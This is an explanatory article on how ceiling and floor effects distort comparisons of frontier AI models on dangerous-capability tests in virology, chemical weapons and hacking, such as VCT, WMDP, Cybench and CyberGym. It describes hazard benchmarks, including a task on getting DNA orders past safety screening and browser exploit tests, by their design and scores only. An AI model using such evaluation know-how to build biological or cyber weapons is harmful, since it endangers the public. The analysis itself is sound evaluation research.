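# Ceiling and floor effects in dangerous-capability tests, and what they hide when developers' AI models are compared

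## What does it mean for a test to reach its ceiling or its floor?

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to do AI research on its own. Some are sets of questions, for example on how to troubleshoot a virology experiment. Others are more like exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer network, or volunteers draft a plan with a model's help while a control group has only the internet.

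Developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run these tests on their own models and publish the results in a system card, the report released with a new model. Several have also promised, in their safety frameworks, to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives as a typical threshold the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model tests clearly below that level, the developer "rules out" the capability and can release the model without the extra safeguards.

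Outside organisations also run tests, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on such evaluators before release, but often give them limited access, information and time. SecureBio, for instance, had about a week in April 2026 with pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

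### Why people compare scores across developers

A developer can argue that a new model is safe to release by showing that it is less capable than a model that has already passed review. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), the developer infers that it poses no greater risk. This inference is valid only if weaker models score lower on the benchmarks. If both models score 97%, the developer can't infer from the scores that the new model is less capable.

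People outside the companies also have reasons to compare models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that the big developers' biological thresholds are fairly similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a level at which a model gives meaningful help to people with few resources and a moderate science background. Two equally capable models should therefore trigger similar safeguards, whoever built them, and outsiders could check this if the scores were comparable. Ho and Berg also raise the possibility that developers have an incentive to test lightly or under-report, because a high score brings extra safety work.

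Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks, by which they mean automatically graded question sets, are the only evaluations that anyone can easily compare over time and across laboratories. Outsiders cannot, for example, repeat Anthropic's 2025 trial of AI help with bioweapons planning on an OpenAI model. Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that Anthropic did not publish. Ho and Berg's claim is a little too strong, because an outside body can put several companies' models through the same exercise, as AISI has done with simulated network attacks. But it fairly describes what the developers themselves publish. Ho and Berg add that, apart from public benchmarks that the best models have already nearly maxed out, it is rare to know how one company's model does on another company's test.

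### Ceiling, floor and headroom

A test's ceiling is the highest score a model can reach on it. In theory this is usually 100%, but errors in the answer key can lower it, as Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

The floor is the lowest score a test yields in practice, and it depends on the format. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores about 25%, which is the floor, so a score of 27% is almost no evidence of knowledge. The floor is lower in one version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), where the model must select every correct statement and none of the wrong ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

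Tests of whether a model can complete a task have a floor of zero, and all-or-nothing scoring makes it easy to score there. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently. It will finish the task about once in a thousand attempts. A better model that gets each step right 70% of the time will still finish only 2.8% of its attempts. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on desktop computer tasks, reports that two models of very different size each completed two of 140 tasks (1.4%). With partial credit for sub-goals, the larger model scored 12.9% and the smaller one 8.9%.

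Headroom, the distance between the best current score and the ceiling, can vanish quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had near-100% success rates on the longest tasks in one of AISI's hacking suites.

At either end of its scale, a test loses its discriminative power, which is its ability to show a real difference between two models. Ho, Denain and colleagues give examples using OpenAI's models. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an easy test of everyday reasoning.

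### The same difference in ability, measured three ways

A small model from item response theory makes the effect exact. Item response theory is the statistics of exams: it estimates how hard each question (item) is and how able each test-taker is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use for AI benchmarks, the probability of a correct answer is

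P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Ability and difficulty sit on one scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. When ability is far above difficulty, P flattens out near 100%, and when it is far below, P flattens out near zero. Take two models, one of ability 4 and one of ability 5, and give them easy, well-matched and very hard items:

| Item difficulty | Ability 4 | Ability 5 | Gap (before rounding) |
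|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 points |

The models are the same in every row and only the items change. The gap between their scores shrinks from 24.5 points to almost nothing as the items get either easier or harder.

On the easy items, the weaker model still makes about 2.7 times as many mistakes as the stronger one, getting 1.8% wrong compared with 0.67%. But mistakes are so rare that it takes a very long test to count them reliably. If each item is an independent trial and the expected gap must be 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% criterion, a test needs about 30 items of difficulty 4.5, about 730 of difficulty 0, or nearly 2,000 of difficulty 10. Hazard tests often have fewer than 730 questions. VCT has 322, and a set of bioweapons knowledge questions that Anthropic used in 2025 had 33.

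Guessing narrows the gap further. With four answer options, the curve starts at 25% instead of zero, and the gap on the well-matched items falls from 24.5 points to 18.4, because lucky guesses help the weaker model more. Items also differ in how steep their curves are, which psychometricians call discrimination. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an early application of the theory to AI systems, describes a highly discriminating item as one where a small change in ability can make a big change in the response. In the example without guessing, doubling the steepness widens the gap on the well-matched items to 46 points but shrinks it on the easy items to 0.03, so steeper items help only if they are also at the right difficulty.

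Real tests mix easy and hard items, and the score is an average over the mix. On a test with 90 items of difficulty 0 and 10 of difficulty 4.5, the two models would score about 3.5 points apart, and the ten harder items would account for 2.4 of those points. Sun and colleagues' main argument is that the gap on a leaderboard depends on how a benchmark's questions are distributed by difficulty as well as on the models. They estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that in 10 of them the difficulties were far from evenly spread. They also prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where a test has no items, then in the worst case no number of repeat runs will reveal the improvement. A test at its ceiling has this problem at the top of the scale, where it has no items.

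The formula falsely assumes that one number can represent a model's ability, as Ho, Denain and colleagues concede about their own version of it. Models from different companies have different strengths, but the basic pattern also appears without the formula. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored released results on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, as pass or fail. The original contest scores split the top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. Setting the pass mark at the median human contestant produced a ceiling effect. The top ten became one group, with five models passing 39 of the 40 problems, even though nearly half of all runs beat that human. Raising the mark to the contest winner produced a floor effect on the same tasks, with 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scoring zero on every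 problem.

### Saturated or stagnated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of tie at the top of a leaderboard. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

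Older benchmarks reached their ceilings before the dangerous-capability tests did. Most new image-recognition models score near the top of ImageNet, and the leading language models get almost identical scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. When exams became too easy, researchers wrote harder ones, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in software projects, look more like stagnation. Dong and colleagues found that the top ten systems in September 2026 each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and that no two differed significantly. Together the ten solved 91% of the tasks, so a single system could apparently still do better. Part of the tie comes from the marking. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median system's passing fixes, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points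 apart.

Saturated and stagnated tests need different remedies. A saturated test needs harder items, or a score that gives credit above the old pass mark. A stagnated test may need more tasks or a better answer key, or just a better model. Akhtar and colleagues note that stagnated benchmarks have begun to distinguish between models again after a change in how models work, such as the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

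It can be hard to know which label applies, because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that many frequently failed SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. If enough tasks have this flaw, the true ceiling is well below 100% and the top ten are closer to it than they look. Akhtar and colleagues do not solve this problem, because they use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. Their saturation index, which measures how tightly the top scores cluster, can also be high for a benchmark on which every model does badly.

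### Passing the experts is a different event

System cards often compare a model with human specialists, but a model that beats them has not necessarily reached the test's ceiling. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic declared VCT saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the expert virologists' average of 22.1%.

Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, and on the definition above they are right. The best score on VCT at the time was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3, and errors in the answer key could not plausibly account for the rest of the marks. Akhtar and colleagues point out more generally that models can match or beat people on a test and still differ measurably from one another. On a test as hard as VCT, the expert average is near the bottom of the scale.

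A more charitable reading of what Anthropic wrote is that VCT could no longer help it rule anything out, because its models had passed the expert average of 22.1%, which it had used as its threshold for concern. The test was still useful for comparing models. Eleven months later, SecureBio ran VCT on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test and every other model SecureBio had tested. That left at most 48 points of headroom, or less if the answer key still contains errors.

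## How close to the ceiling are the biology and chemistry hazard tests?

By mid-2025, the three public tests that developers used most in their reports on biological risk were VCT, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and parts of the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench). Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that AI models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, but not VCT.

That judgement has held up. The best VCT score rose from 44% in April 2025 to 59% in July 2026, so the test still had a good deal of headroom, although the leading developers were often only a few points apart. Among newer biology tests, the best models score about 60% on some, and several models already have perfect scores on one small test.

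### WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so the floor, the score expected from random guessing, is 25%.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because a public test can't contain real weapons instructions, the writers aimed for knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as an earlier step in the same line of research. They also held back 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive. Li and colleagues tried two open models on these private questions, and both scored about as well as they did on the public ones, which suggests that the public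 set is a reasonable stand-in for the private one.

WMDP was also a tool for research on "unlearning", which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Li and colleagues' method cut the biology score of Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the floor. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

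This purpose helps explain why WMDP scores approached the ceiling so fast. Unlearning researchers need questions that ordinary models can answer, because otherwise there is nothing to remove. But these questions do little to help compare the best models. When WMDP came out in March 2024, Yi-34B was within 24 points of a perfect biology score. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 68% of the answers.

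Ho and Berg take expert scores on the biology subset from two 2025 studies, one by Justen and one by Dev and colleagues at RAND. Ho and Berg's chart covers WMDP and about ten other biology and chemistry tests. In early 2023 most models scored below the expert baselines. By June 2025 the best models scored clearly above them and were approaching a perfect score on most of the tests. Ho and Berg add that many WMDP questions read like a science quiz and resemble real laboratory work much less than VCT questions do.

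### Chemistry

There is much less evidence about chemistry than about biology. WMDP-Chem is the only chemistry benchmark in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's first model, Beam, with twelve other open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run). According to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic did no dedicated expert probing for chemical weapons and relied on monitoring and on filters that block dangerous requests.

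The open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP-Chem. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, its predecessor GLM-5.2 scored 77.5%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 77.0%. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is five questions out of 408, which is too small to rank the two developers. Beam scored 62.4%. After the same correction for guessing, the scores are about 50% for Beam and 71% for GLM-5.3.

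A best score of 78% in 2026 looks low for a test that Ho and Berg called largely saturated in 2025. The scoring method may be part of the reason. Reflection AI gave each model the question and took whichever of the letters A to D the model assigned the highest probability, without letting it write anything. Li and colleagues scored their models the same way in 2024, and the method takes little compute and is easy to repeat. However, models that normally reason at length before answering would probably score higher if they were allowed to do so. The 22 points between GLM-5.3's score and 100% are therefore weak evidence that WMDP-Chem has any headroom left for models that can reason first.

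### LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science. Its authors wanted to measure whether a model could be a useful assistant in a biology lab, and they didn't design it as a test of dangerous abilities. Developers nevertheless borrow four of its subsets for their safety reports:

- **ProtocolQA** tests troubleshooting. The question writers took a published lab protocol, changed or removed a step, and described the bad result that might follow. The model has to find the correction.
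- **SeqQA** covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
- **Cloning Scenarios** covers multi-step plans for copying and joining pieces of DNA.
- **FigQA** covers interpreting figures from scientific papers.

All four are multiple choice, so a model can gain marks by guessing. They can also be short. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open model for programming, lists 82 questions for ProtocolQA, so each question is worth about 1.2 percentage points.

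Ho and Berg's expert baselines for these subsets come from the original 2024 paper. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the test's successor, reports that models have since passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios. It repeats the original paper's warning that the human evaluation on that subset had problems, so "above human level" is a shaky claim there.

Ho and Berg describe LAB-Bench as largely saturated, which fits some of its subsets better than others. Laurent and colleagues cite several subsets on which models are close to saturation or above human level, but report that DbQA, in which a model must look up entries in biological databases, is still difficult for current models. ProtocolQA was very hard when it came out, even as multiple choice, and OpenAI later wrote a version in which the model has to produce the answer itself.

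Ho and Berg have a different complaint about ProtocolQA. Its errors are artificial, and a real attacker could simply look up the correct protocol.

### VCT

SecureBio built VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The test's 322 questions are mostly about why a virology experiment went wrong and what to do next. The test excludes general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

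In the usual format, each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. The chance of getting a question right by guessing is about 6% with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

The expert average of 22.1% comes from virologists who could use the internet and answered only questions in their own sub-fields. Models have to answer every question, so the comparison favours the experts.

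The table below shows how scores have changed. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which tracks published results. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic measured Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The last column lists a model from another developer if it scored within three points of the row's model and came out within about six months of it.

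| Released or tested | Model | Developer | Score | Close rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 35% | |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 31% | GPT-4.5 Preview, 28% |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 44% | Claude Opus 4.1, 43% |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 38% | o4-mini, 37% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 43% | o3, 44% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 48% | |
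| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | OpenAI | 52.0% | |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about 54% | Claude Mythos 5, 56% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 56% | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 59% | |

The best VCT score rose by about 15 points in the 15 months from o3 to Opus 5, or roughly a point a month. At that pace, the test would still have a lot of headroom at the end of 2026. Even a much faster rise would leave some, since getting within a few points of 100% would take more than twice the gain made since o3.

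VCT also still separates weak models from strong ones. The model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored roughly as well as the human experts on the test's text-only questions, far below the best models. Anthropic's models also differed, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 45% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 47%.

Ho and Berg exempt VCT from saturation when they discuss the three tests one by one, but they write in their summary that the publicly described benchmarks have all rapidly saturated. That is true of VCT only if "saturated" means that models have outscored the experts.

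### How much the gaps between developers mean

Even when scores are well below a test's ceiling, they can be a poor guide to which developer is ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 differ by about two points, and different people tested them using different methods.

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5, including one not trained to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each evaluation. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, but picking the best of several results also raises the reported score. SecureBio instead averaged at least ten runs of a single pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

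The software around the model also affects its score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model without Codex, OpenAI's coding-agent software. SecureBio describes GPT-5.6 Sol as better on VCT than any model it had previously tested, while Anthropic reports 56% for Mythos 5. Both can be true because SecureBio compared GPT-5.6 Sol only with models it had tested itself.

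SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin is small because it covers only how much the average varies when the same model answers the same questions again. It leaves out differences in software, the choice of snapshot, and the selection of questions. With 322 questions, question selection alone gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points in either direction. A comparison of two models on the same questions can be more precise than this, but it requires both sets of answers.

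Refusals also make scores harder to compare. GPT-5.5 didn't refuse any VCT questions, but on a related test about human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what those models know, while leaving them out means comparing models on different questions.

A three-point lead can also be misleading between two models from the same company. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on VCT, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 more capable in biology. When Anthropic had both models plan a protein-design project on their own, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other delivered none.

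### Why VCT lasted longer

The scoring rule probably explains much of this. If a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, it will get the whole question right only 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of five), which is also Opus 5's score. On the same assumptions, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly. These are only rough illustrations, because real questions vary in their number of statements and the judgements aren't independent, but they suggest that the best models are closer to the ceiling than a score of 59% implies.

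The rule also stretches the upper end of the scale, which is where the best models are:

| Statements judged correctly | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 3.1% |
| 60% | 7.8% |
| 65% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 77.4% |
| 99% | 95.1% |

On VCT, a model that improves from 90% to 95% on individual statements gains 18 points, while one that improves from 60% to 65% gains less than four. Marking each statement separately would give five points in both cases. All-or-nothing marking therefore makes VCT better at separating strong models and worse at separating weak ones.

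It also lowers the ceiling, because mistakes in the answer key add up in the same way. If the key is wrong on 1% of the statements, a perfect model scores about 95% on five-statement questions. If it is wrong on 2%, the model scores about 90%.

The tests also differ in the kind of knowledge they require. Ho and Berg point out that VCT was meant to contain questions whose answers people couldn't find on the internet, and that many of them rely on tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Experts scored low even with internet access, which suggests that the questions largely meet this aim. LAB-Bench draws on published information, and WMDP tests textbook-style knowledge.

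Later models may also have seen WMDP's questions and answers in training, since anyone has been able to download the test since March 2024. Developers get VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, as quoted by TakeoverBench. That should make leaks less likely, though it can't rule them out.

The evidence that images made VCT last longer is weaker. Although 221 of its 322 questions include an image, models have become good at reading images. Laurent and colleagues found that the leading models are impressive at understanding a figure or table when given it, but do much worse when they first have to find the right paper. Text-only questions were also hard for people. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT's 2026 revision, about the same as on the original test.

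Because some questions include images, evaluators can use only part of the test for text-only models, and readers can't compare those scores with scores on the full set.

Reflection AI, for example, used the text-only part of the revision, VCT-V2, which came out in July 2026 and has 279 questions, 107 of them without images. GLM-5.2 led the 13 open-weight models with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52%, and two Kimi models had 50.5%. Each model answered each question three times, so GLM-5.2's lead over Beam amounts to 14 correct answers out of 321. These results don't show that the open models have caught up with the best closed models in the table above, which had similar scores but on a different set of questions.

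### The successor tests

SecureBio has since built three more knowledge tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is modelled on VCT and covers viruses that experts consider especially worrying. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has the same format but covers routine lab methods. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 free-response questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A grader checks each answer against a list of things it must and must not contain, so guessing adds almost nothing to a model's score.

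| Test | Questions | Experts | OpenAI model (SecureBio's tests) | Best open-weight model (Reflection AI's tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT | 100 | median below 31% | GPT-5.5, 64.7% | Beam, 61.0% |
| MBCT | 200 | median below 33% | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 60% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| WCB | 96 | average below 14% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 68% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The 13 open-weight models scored between 48.3% and 61% on HPCT. Beam had 61%, GLM-5.2 had 60.7%, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max each had 60%. Reflection AI ranks Beam first and notes that only one point, or three correct answers out of 300, separates the top five. HPCT therefore doesn't distinguish between these five developers' models, even though all of them are about 40 points short of a perfect score, and scores look like they have plateaued for this group. It isn't clear why the models stopped at the same level. The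 true ceiling could be lower than 100%, or the models could share the same gaps in their knowledge.

MBCT scores also cluster near 60%, this time across a closed model and open ones. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59%, slightly behind Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two evaluators didn't use identical set-ups, so a difference of about a point is weak evidence of a difference in capability.

WCB still separates models, with about 20 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and the best open-weight model. Some of that gap may come from the grading, because Reflection AI used a jury of three AI models, and a different grader might be more or less strict. Scores also differ between versions of the same model. SecureBio measured 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Two months later it put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%.

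LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks. Laurent and colleagues replaced most of the multiple-choice questions with open answers, and in many tasks the model must now find the right paper, file or database entry itself. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task, so the new version leaves much more room below the ceiling.

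Some of that headroom depends on whether the evaluator gives the models tools. When the models could search the web and run code, their scores on the DNA sequence and cloning tasks rose substantially and moved closer together. Laurent and colleagues call tool use a "great equalizer" on these tasks. Two models that score differently without tools may therefore score about the same when they have them.

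The clearest new ceiling comes from tests in which a model has to complete a task. In one part of SecureBio's ABC-Bench, an agent has to split a DNA sequence into pieces that a lab could order and reassemble. In Reflection AI's tests, GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. With only ten problems, the test left little room for differences between models. Scores were much lower on a companion task about getting DNA orders past safety screening, where the highest was Kimi K3's 46.2%.

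Anthropic worked with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science to develop two long virology exercises that cover the planning of an entire project. Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 out of 1 on them, so they are also getting close to the ceiling.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory to find out which biology tasks still distinguish between models (*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND, August 2026). Many no longer do, but a set of harder tasks still does. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark can hide that progress because it includes the easy items that every recent model gets right.

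Anthropic had a similar experience with a test it ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model studies data on RNA sequences, then predicts how well other sequences work and designs better ones. Anthropic originally reported the best design and the accuracy of the predictions across all sequences. It later found that, for the same task and data, the median design and the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences were better at showing differences between its most recent models.

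## Can models from two developers tie on a test and still differ?

Yes, and the best-documented example comes from hacking tests in spring 2026, when some observers judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about equally capable. Scores on many of the tests they relied on were close to the ceiling, and Mythos Preview did better on harder tests. The apparent tie also arose partly because some of the published scores came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

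Anthropic's models had already tied at the top of a test called Cybench. Those results are easier to interpret because one company tested every model.

### Cybench reaches 100%

Cybench is a public set of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges from four hacking competitions. In each one, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company used Cybench partly because it made comparison with other developers' models easier.

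Anthropic never ran all 40 challenges, citing infrastructure and timing problems, and the number it ran fell from card to card. The main score is the share of first attempts that succeed, averaged over repeated trials:

| Anthropic system card | Challenges run | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 39 | 0.82 | | | |
| Opus 4.6 | 37 | 0.79 | | 0.93 | |
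| Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | | 0.90 | 0.93 | |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the text of its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic states only that model's score. The other three figures in the bottom row come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's hacking chapter, which transcribes them from a chart.

Opus 4.6 went from 0.93 to 1.00 without any change to the model. Anthropic explains that it had found grading errors that counted successful submissions as failures. Using 35 challenges instead of 37 may also have raised the score, but it can't explain the whole rise if all 35 were in the earlier set. Even if Opus 4.6 had almost always failed the two that Anthropic dropped, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 0.98.

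In February, grading errors probably kept the ceiling below 100%. They also made it risky to compare scores from different cards. Mythos Preview's seven-point lead over the score in the Opus 4.6 card (1.00 versus 0.93) disappears when both models are graded the same way.

The tie at 1.00 may not be exact either. Mythos Preview had ten trials on each challenge and succeeded in all 350. Opus 4.6 had 30 trials on each, and its score would still round to 1.00 with up to five failures in 1,050 attempts. If the attempts are independent, even 350 successes out of 350 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.85%, so a model that fails once in 120 attempts could look the same as one that fails once in 10,000.

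Anthropic also reported how many challenges a model solved at least once in 30 attempts, and this measure reaches the ceiling sooner. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 100% on this measure, although their first-attempt scores differed. On a wider set of capture-the-flag challenges that included the Cybench ones, Anthropic reported the same result for both models in every category, with each solving 45 of 49.

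Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February. In April, it wrote that the test was no longer "sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and that the company was considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results at all. By September, its system cards included several much harder cyber tests.

### The same models on harder tests

The April card also has results from two tests with more headroom. The table combines the figures in the card with those that *Section 3* transcribes from its charts:

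| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CyberGym | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Firefox exploits | | 4.4% | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox exploits, two easiest bugs removed | | 12.0% | 7.6% | 85.2% |

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in a real open-source project. The model gets a description of the flaw and has to write something that triggers it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which tied on Cybench, are 16 points apart on CyberGym. The gap is about 240 tasks, or roughly ten standard errors if each task is an independent trial.

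The gap may be smaller than the figures in the April card suggest. Epoch AI later used 74% for Opus 4.6, matching a note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. With that figure the gap is nine points, or about six standard errors, still too large to be due to chance.

The formula from the first section shows why Cybench could miss a gap of this size. If all the CyberGym tasks were equally hard, going from 67% to 83% would mean a rise in ability of about 0.9 units. If Opus 4.6's true failure rate on Cybench is 0.3%, a model with 0.9 units more ability would fail about 0.12% of the time. In 350 attempts, we would expect about one failure from Opus 4.6 and 0.4 from the stronger model, which is too small a difference to detect.

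This calculation assumes that Cybench and CyberGym measure the same ability, which they may not. Cybench's competition puzzles have flaws that someone planted for players to find, while CyberGym uses flaws in working software. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may be equally good at the puzzles and differ only on real code. Cybench scores can't show whether this is true, since both models get everything right. Either way, the tie doesn't show that the models are equally good at hacking.

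The gap is much larger on a test that Anthropic built around the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had helped find security bugs in Firefox 147 that the browser's developer, Mozilla, has since fixed. Anthropic gives a model 50 groups of crashes from that version and asks it to turn one into a working attack on the browser's JavaScript engine. The test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences. Each model gets 250 runs, and a run earns half marks for partial control and full marks for running arbitrary code.

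Mythos Preview achieved at least partial control in 84.0% of runs and ran arbitrary code in 72.4%. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had tied on the 49 capture-the-flag challenges, but Opus 4.6 achieved at least partial control in 15.2% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4.4%.

Those 250 runs provide less independent evidence than 250 separate tests would, because Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed both bugs, Mythos Preview's total hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it executed arbitrary code fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Sonnet 4.6 improved and overtook Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had been recognising the two promising bugs but failing to exploit them, and that it explored more widely without them. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore solid, but the order of the two weaker models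 depends on which bugs are in the test.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and described its hacking skills as a leap. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe.

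Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and gave two reasons why the models had looked so similar.

#### The ceiling

Many of the tests people first used to compare the two models were close to saturated. Epoch AI says Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench and CyberGym.

CyberGym is on that list even though a score of 83% seems to leave 17 points of headroom. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, which would lower the ceiling to 95%. It suspects that the true ceiling is lower still. The instructions don't make clear that a model must trigger the described flaw and no other, and the best models crash the software at least 95% of the time when any crash counts. Many of the marks that Mythos Preview lost may therefore come from triggering the wrong bug. So although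 CyberGym easily separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, it may be a poor way to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

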